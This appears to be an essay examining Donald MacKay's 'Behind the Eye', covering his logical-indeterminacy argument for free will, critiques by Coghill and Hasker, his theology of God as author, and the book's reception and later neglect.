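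Coghill thinks that Hasker came close to the main flaw, which he identifies as a confusion between two statements:

- Necessarily, if B then A: □(B → A)
- If B, then necessarily A: B → □A

The first statement means that A happens in every possible world where the brain is in state B. The second means that if the brain is in state B in this world, A happens in every possible world, which is absurd. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but he could have married, so he is not necessarily unmarried. Coghill argues that determinism implies only the first statement, whereas MacKay treated the action itself as inevitable for the observer. The subject can accept the first statement as readily as anyone else.

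The charge would be correct if MacKay used "inevitable" in the logician's sense, but he probably did not. He seems to have meant that an event is inevitable for you if you would be wrong to disbelieve in it, whatever you believe. Coghill objects that even the time of sunset is conditional. He once told an audience in Birmingham that the sun would set at 5.41, and they accepted this until he explained that he meant sunset in Livingston. The story shows that people leave conditions unstated, but not that sunset depends on anyone's beliefs, which was the only kind of dependence MacKay wanted to exclude.

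Coghill's own version compares two worlds. In one, the observer keeps quiet, the brain is in state B, and A follows. In the other, she tells the subject, and the brain is not in state B. "Not B" and "necessarily, if B then A" together imply neither that A will happen nor that it won't. Coghill concludes that both are possible and that the informed subject's future is open.

This does not follow, because the informed brain is still in some definite state, and if determinism is true, the laws of nature fix what comes next. A contrary person who is told she will choose tea chooses coffee, as surely as she would have chosen tea if nobody had spoken. Similarly, if all you know about a shop's hours is that it is always closed on Sundays, you can't work out whether it is open on Monday, but its hours may still be fixed. Coghill could say, correctly, that nobody can give the subject a full description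 of her new state either, but that repeats MacKay's original argument.

### Responsibility or self-knowledge?

In 1971, replying to the philosopher John Watkins, MacKay conceded that the subject has no reason to deny that distant observers can correctly predict his choice. He said a subject who thought he could prove their secret expectations wrong would be deluding himself.

MacKay still has a strong argument against fatalism. Suppose you are wondering whether to take a bribe, and a scientist tells you that your choice is already determined by the state of your brain. You can't treat this as a reason to stop thinking, because her prediction took your thinking into account and assumed that you had not heard from her. MacKay also made the fair point that a person with a reliable brain has less of an excuse than one whose brain misfires at random.

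MacKay's argument establishes a limit on what people can be told about themselves, but it does not by itself show that they are responsible for what they do. Blame usually comes from other people after the event. A judge is in the observer's position, and by the next day so is the culprit, who can then accept a full description of the brain state that led to the crime. The argument also changes nothing for someone who believes, as Hasker does, that a free act cannot have a sufficient prior cause. Karl Popper had already argued in 1950 that even a calculating machine can't have complete knowledge of a system of which it is a part, and nobody would hold the machine responsible on that account. To establish responsibility, MacKay needs his other conditions, that the decision is the person's own and that she is in a position to make it.

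### God as author

Believers have a similar problem with God, who may know or even decide what people will do. MacKay held what he called a "tough-minded" view of God as "the author of all that is" (page 209). He developed a comparison that the novelist Dorothy L. Sayers had made in 1941. In a detective story, the butler pours the poison and the poison kills the victim. The author is not another cause within the story, but nothing in it would exist without her. MacKay thought that God similarly gives being to all events without being one of the physical causes among them. Divine sovereignty therefore differs from physical determinism, since an author can write a scene that nothing earlier in the story explains.

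MacKay then applied logical indeterminacy to the script. If God told you what you do next in the story and you believed it, you would no longer be the character the story describes (page 210). He hoped this would settle the old dispute between Calvinists, who emphasise God's decree, and Arminians, who emphasise human choice.

But an author can write a story in which a character is told his fate. Oedipus hears that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and he does both while trying to avoid them. He is still the character the play was written about. An author is also in a stronger position than Hasker's observer, because she decides how the character will react.

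### God in dialogue

MacKay next considered two people in conversation, each using a cerebroscope to try to make a complete map of the other's cognitive mechanism. But my map of you must include your map of me, so I would need a complete description of myself, which I can't have. Neither of us can fully specify the conversation, although an outsider who took no part in it could. MacKay suggested that trying for such complete knowledge of another person can bring on mental illness, and that it is wiser to settle for less detail.

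MacKay argued that the same logic would apply to God. A God who converses with people shares with them a future that is undetermined for both, so God in dialogue cannot have the complete knowledge that God as author has (page 211). He concluded that taking dialogue with God seriously makes "untenable any Single Person model of the Deity". He did not offer this as a proof that God exists.

The argument has two weak points. First, an observer can chat with you about the weather while keeping her prediction to herself, so conversation alone doesn't take away what she knows about you. MacKay needs the further claim that God's next remark is undecided until God makes it, which suits a participant who lives in time. Second, even if the author and the participant know different things, they might be one person in two roles. Christians have traditionally said something like this about Jesus, who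 was ignorant of some things as a man and knew everything as God. Tinker worries that MacKay comes close to believing in several gods, and suggests returning to Calvin's teaching that the Son came to earth without leaving heaven.

Coghill goes further than MacKay by arguing that no person, even a divine one, can know their own complete state. He concludes that only a God of several persons could know everything, with each supplying what another lacks. He admits that this would work as well with two persons or four. The argument also assumes that God would face the same difficulty as humans. Our descriptions of ourselves go out of date because we add a belief after the description is finished, but a timeless God would never have to add one.

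### Foretelling

The hardest case for MacKay comes from the Gospels. Jesus tells Peter, "You will deny me three times before the cock crows." Peter protests, but then denies him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jesus cannot be mistaken according to Christian theology, so it is hard to see how Peter's denials were free.

Coghill put this to MacKay after one of the lectures. MacKay's only answer was that Jesus's prediction was like a parent encouraging a child by saying the child will win a race. The comparison is poor because the parent may be wrong and says it to help it come true, whereas Jesus was not encouraging Peter to deny him.

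Coghill answers that the denial was some hours away and that Peter had forgotten the warning by then, since Luke says he "remembered" it afterwards. MacKay had allowed in *The Clockwork Image* that you may be obliged to believe a prediction if it is vague enough or far enough ahead. Coghill's answer explains how the prediction could stay true after Peter heard it, but it creates a problem for MacKay. If Peter would have been right to believe Jesus at supper, and was wrong not to, then by MacKay's own test the denial was already inevitable for him.

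The theory better fits the story of King Hezekiah, which Tinker discusses in the second part of his article. The prophet Isaiah tells Hezekiah that he is about to die. Hezekiah prays, and God gives him fifteen more years. Tinker takes the prophecy as a prediction that would have come true if the king had not believed it. Coghill doubts that the case is relevant, because dying is not a decision.

### After death

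If a person's mental life exists only as embodied in a brain, death seems to end it. MacKay accepted in his last lecture that there is "nothing automatic about immortality" (page 259), but he asked how closely a person depends on one particular body. When a bomb destroys an electric sign, someone who has read the message can write it out elsewhere. Engineers can replace every component of a computer that answers questions about trains, and it will still be the same enquiry service. In the same way, he suggested, a person might live again in a new body if God chose.

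MacKay had taken this comparison a long way. In 1979 he wrote that "the fate of our present embodiment is of no consequence", and he preferred "re-embodiment" to "resurrection", a word Norman noticed he avoided in the lecture. MacKay now said it would be absurd to identify a person with "simply the information-flow pattern" in the nervous system (page 264), and that our present embodiment is "not irrelevant" (page 271). He also mentioned Paul's image of a seed, which is very different from the plant that grows from it but still connected to it. Gifford lecturers may not argue from scripture, so he could use the image to explain the Christian hope but not to support it.

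Norman traces the change to a paper that MacKay gave in 1984. If the brain works partly by physical experiment, as MacKay believed, then memories and skills are in the tissue itself, and nobody can extract them like a program from a computer. MacKay wrote that "matter matters." The change is harder to see in the published chapter because Valerie MacKay added a remark about "discontinuity of embodiment" that her husband had made in the question session. The phrase could suggest a completely new body, but he was answering a question about the gap in time between death and resurrection.

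According to DeLashmutt, MacKay's final answer grounds the whole self in God, the author and creator. MacKay had long held that God's will determines who is who. But if God made two people with your memories, they could not both be you, and it isn't clear on what basis God would choose between them. The principle that identity depends partly on physical matter would help, since two bodies can't both contain the same brain tissue, but it is harder to reconcile with the hope of life after death for someone who has been cremated.

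## How was the book received, and what did reviewers dispute?

Most of the evidence about the early reception of *Behind the Eye* comes from one long review, *An I Behind the Eye*, which Walter Thorson published in March 1992 in a journal for Christian scientists. Thorson, a chemist, knew MacKay and shared his faith but disagreed with some of his philosophy. His review shows how a sympathetic scientist from another field responded to the book, but not how brain researchers or secular philosophers responded.

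### Praise and complaints

Thorson especially liked that the book presents MacKay's philosophy alongside the research that prompted it. He complained that theologians and apologists had often treated MacKay's views as abstractions and then dismissed them unfairly, which was easier to do with short works such as *The Clockwork Image*. Readers of *Behind the Eye* reach the argument about freedom only after eight chapters on the brain, so they know what problems MacKay was trying to solve. Thorson still doubted that MacKay had found adequate grounds for moral responsibility, but he thought critics would now have to address the science as well.

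A month later, the Victoria Institute's *Faith and Thought Bulletin* (1992) printed a dispute of this sort in Melvin Tinker's review of *Reason and Faith*, by Roger Forster and Paul Marston. MacKay had written that a brain malfunction can reduce a person's responsibility by weakening the link between decision and action. Forster and Marston objected that "brain malfunction" belongs to the brain story and "rational decision" to the I-story, so by his own rules MacKay could not combine them. Tinker replied that MacKay had never said the stories were unrelated, and that if the brain embodies the person, damage to it can affect what the person decides.

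Tinker was right about that. An electrician can say that a blown fuse wiped out an advertisement without confusing volts with words. But MacKay wanted to keep the word "cause" for links within one level, so he would have to say the damage causes further changes in the brain, and changes in the person's thinking correspond to them. Tinker added that logical indeterminacy may not hold in such cases, because the predicted event may happen whatever the patient believes. An epileptic seizure would be an example. MacKay could use this to distinguish a seizure from a decision, but it doesn't solve the problem of the settled tea drinker.

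Thorson compared *Behind the Eye* with other recent books about minds and machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to copying human minds into computers. Thorson found the book chilling and thought it revealed more about Moravec than about the state of artificial intelligence, but he recommended it for the issues it raises about faster and more complex computers. MacKay seemed to him much more balanced, and closer to the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that no computer program could reproduce human understanding, and to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose case histories in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* often describe brain disorders from the patient's point of view.

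MacKay and Penrose have less in common than this suggests. Both doubted that the brain works entirely by following rules, but Penrose looked for what was missing in undiscovered physics, and MacKay distrusted appeals to that kind of gap in knowledge.

Thorson admitted he had not always enjoyed the book. He called himself an intuitive, "fuzzy" thinker and sometimes felt MacKay was arguing him into a wild conclusion against his better judgement. He told readers to expect pleasures "more like nutmeats than nectar". He attributed the dry style to MacKay's wish to be exact, since some essays in *The Open Mind* (1988) are much more relaxed.

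Some of the visual demonstrations did not work for him, either because the instructions were incomplete or because, at his age, he had trouble combining the views from his two eyes at close range. He had as much trouble with a 1991 article on vision by the psychologist Bela Julesz, and he asked for fuller captions. These failures matter because the book treats conscious experience as data, and readers for whom a demonstration fails have to trust someone else's report instead of having the evidence in their own I-story.

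### Chance and new ideas

Thorson found the chapter "Where Do Ideas Come From?" the least convincing. In it, MacKay suggested that creative thinking might depend on brain processes that are in some sense random. He thought this fitted with the theory of evolution, in which chance produces variations and natural selection keeps some of them. He also said that nobody knew whether this randomness was physically fundamental.

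An anagram shows why that qualification makes sense. The letters A, E, H, R and T have 120 possible orders, and at least three of them spell common words ("earth", "heart" and "hater"). A program that shuffles the letters at random and looks up each result in a dictionary will find one of these words about once in 40 tries. The shuffling is random in that it ignores which orders are words. It need not be physically random, because the program can shuffle by a fixed rule that would repeat the same sequence if restarted.

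The program would also be useless without the dictionary. If people get ideas in a similar way, something in the brain has to recognise the good ones, and MacKay's supervisory level would be an obvious candidate.

Thorson thought MacKay was conceding too much to scientific fashion. He saw no reason to assume in advance that chance and physics explain everything about living things, and thought there might be laws of life that are compatible with physics but have no necessary connection with it. Biologists were making progress by assuming that organisms follow orderly "programs", and Thorson wanted them to find out how the programs work before explaining how they arose. He noted that MacKay himself had criticised the behaviourists' once-fashionable rules about evidence. He also worried about MacKay's supposed dualism, because if scientists describe the source of an idea as random and religious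 believers describe it as meaningful, the two accounts will never be connected.

MacKay's tentative wording addresses part of this criticism. He had not claimed that physics leaves anything to chance, so he could still assume determinism in his argument for freedom. Thorson also acknowledged that MacKay was not committed to the hypothesis. The wording does not address Thorson's deeper complaint that chance and physical law may not be the only options. But Thorson gave no example of a law of life independent of physics, and an orderly program can use chance. The immune system, for example, produces a huge variety of antibodies by shuffling pieces of genes largely at random, and then multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader.

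A random source of ideas need not threaten responsibility either, if the person still judges them. Someone who happens to think of stealing a wallet is not to blame for the thought, but would be to blame for taking the wallet. According to DeLashmutt, MacKay also considered in this chapter whether such an account of thought might challenge belief in a personal God. His idea of God as author gave him a reply, since an author creates a story's accidents as well as its orderly events.

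### Did MacKay misread Polanyi?

The next chapter, "Knowing More than We Can Tell", is about tacit knowledge. MacKay took the idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whom he met in 1949, according to Coghill. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but this does not mean he can tell anyone how he keeps his balance.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to it. When you read, for instance, you rely on the letters to attend to the meaning. You can focus on the letters, as a proofreader does, but then you tend to lose the sense of the passage. Polanyi held that we can say what we are attending to but may be unable to say what we are relying on. He used "tacit knowing" to mean the whole activity, including how we combine the clues we rely on into something meaningful.

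According to Thorson, MacKay's explanation was that the brain handles many inputs in parallel. A parallel system can recognise a coherent pattern and ignore details that do not fit. For example, 100 detectors might respond to a face at the same time, each signalling "friend" or "stranger". If 80 signal "friend", the system recognises a friend, and it would still do so if ten of those 80 had signalled "stranger". If the parts of the brain that control speech receive only the result, the person will know the face without being able to say which features they recognised it by.

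Thorson, a self-described "notorious fan" of Polanyi, thought MacKay had misunderstood Polanyi in places. He mentioned the top of page 239 but did not say what the mistake was. Gourlay (2002), in *Tacit knowledge, tacit knowing or behaving?*, suggests a mistake that other writers may have made. Polanyi wrote about tacit *knowing*, which is a process, and many later authors turned it into tacit *knowledge*, a stock of things that people know but can't put into words. DeLashmutt's summary of MacKay's chapter describes it as a stock of knowledge.

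Polanyi and MacKay differ less on pattern recognition. Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, argues that scientists can make discoveries by grasping how clues cohere, and MacKay's parallel system also looks for coherence. But the voting detectors do not explain why a reader who starts looking at the letters loses the meaning. MacKay would need to explain how attention moves between a clue and what it is a clue to. His mechanism explains fairly well why people can't put what they know into words, but it covers only part of what Polanyi meant by knowing.

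Thorson thought MacKay's interest in tacit knowledge was fairly recent. However, the bibliography Haas compiled includes MacKay's 1974 paper "The Mechanics of Tacit Knowing". In it, MacKay argued that programs simulating only the thinking people can put into words will not cover the full range of human intelligence.

MacKay suggested in the lectures that awareness of spiritual realities must be more like tacit knowledge than like knowledge people can spell out. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that believers can't know God unless they can explain how they know, but it doesn't show that they do know God. A cyclist shows that she knows how to ride by staying upright, and someone who recognises a friend can go over and check. It is much harder to think of a similar test for a sense of God's presence. A system that finds coherent patterns and ignores whatever doesn't fit will also find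 patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds.

### Why the ideas faded

In 1992 Haas reported "vigorous discussion" of MacKay's ideas in recent issues of three journals on science and religion. By 2023, according to Coghill, hardly anyone mentioned them. Coghill regretted this because he thought MacKay's contribution to philosophy had lasting value, though he considered the science in the lectures dated.

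He may have this the wrong way round. Coghill himself thinks the argument for freedom contains a modal fallacy and needs rebuilding. Meanwhile, Robinson and Lawrence's paper and Pak's review show that some of MacKay's ideas about vision are still in use.

Coghill also counted 101 references in *Behind the Eye*. Forty are to MacKay's own work, and only 15 of those are clearly philosophical. The self-citations are not very surprising in lectures that sum up a career. It is more revealing that, as Coghill notes, MacKay did not mention in his last decade two papers that had changed the debate about free will, by Harry Frankfurt (1969) and Peter van Inwagen (1975).

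Van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so what follows from them isn't up to us either. The argument doesn't involve predictions or what anyone could be told, so MacKay's point about the limits of prediction does not refute it.

Frankfurt's paper might have helped MacKay. Suppose a scientist has secretly arranged to make you vote for a certain candidate if you show any sign of choosing another. You vote for that candidate for your own reasons, so the scientist never interferes. You could not have voted differently, but you still seem responsible for your vote. If Frankfurt was right, MacKay did not need to show that the future is open in order to defend responsibility.

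Coghill attributes the neglect mainly to MacKay being a scientist first. MacKay published his philosophical ideas and defended them against critics, but he did little to develop them over forty years and seldom went to philosophy conferences. He also had no philosophy students to carry on the work. Coghill had hoped to become one, although he told MacKay that he found the ideas hard to grasp. As a new graduate he went to Keele to ask about a doctorate, but MacKay was about to retire and told him that he couldn't work on the philosophy there anyway.

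Coghill calls these explanations "highly speculative", and in his article on the lectures he says there is no obvious reason for the neglect. The lack of students seems a plausible cause. Obscurity is less likely, at least during MacKay's lifetime, because he published in leading philosophy journals such as *Mind* and well-known philosophers replied to him. But once van Inwagen restated the problem without reference to prediction, philosophers could discuss it for years without coming across the question MacKay had tried to answer.

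### Later readers

Coghill names one exception to the neglect, Norman's 2004 Edinburgh thesis. Norman wanted to help evangelical Christians think about how mind and body are related. Valerie MacKay showed him her husband's private papers. The last chapter of the thesis compares comprehensive realism with newer theories, including one by William Hasker, MacKay's old opponent on free will. Hasker had come to hold that the mind is a distinct thing that emerges from the brain.

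Edwin Mellen Press later published the thesis as a book. In an endorsement, the psychologist Malcolm Jeeves says MacKay had a "major influence" on debates about mind and brain for more than half a century. This is hard to reconcile with Coghill's account, and Jeeves was not a detached judge, since he also wrote the book's foreword.

*The Brain and the Self in the Comprehensive Realism* (Suburo, 2017) is at least one more exception. In it, Suburo uses MacKay's two stories to think about people with dementia. She describes a patient who explained his broken front tooth by saying that his daughter had braked suddenly while driving him. The story was invented, but Suburo argues that it was still his and showed that there was a self telling it. This fits MacKay's definition of the I-story quite well, since a patient who sincerely believes a false memory would be lying if he denied believing it.

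Suburo also applies the distinction to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The pattern across the scalp tends to stay stable for about a tenth of a second and then switch abruptly, and some researchers call these brief patterns "atoms of thought". She accepts evidence that different patterns go with different kinds of thinking, but denies that the patterns make up conscious experience, since they belong to the brain story. MacKay would probably have agreed, but he would not have accepted her remark that the same brain state could give rise to different experiences, because his working assumption rules that out.

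Her claim that a self remains even in advanced dementia is harder to support from MacKay's theory. When patients can no longer tell a story in words, she looks for the self in their gestures and movements. An observer can see these, but MacKay thought that conscious experience depended on a working supervisory system, which severe brain damage might destroy. His theory gives carers a good reason not to treat confused speech as a sign that the self is gone, but it does not guarantee that the self survives all brain damage.
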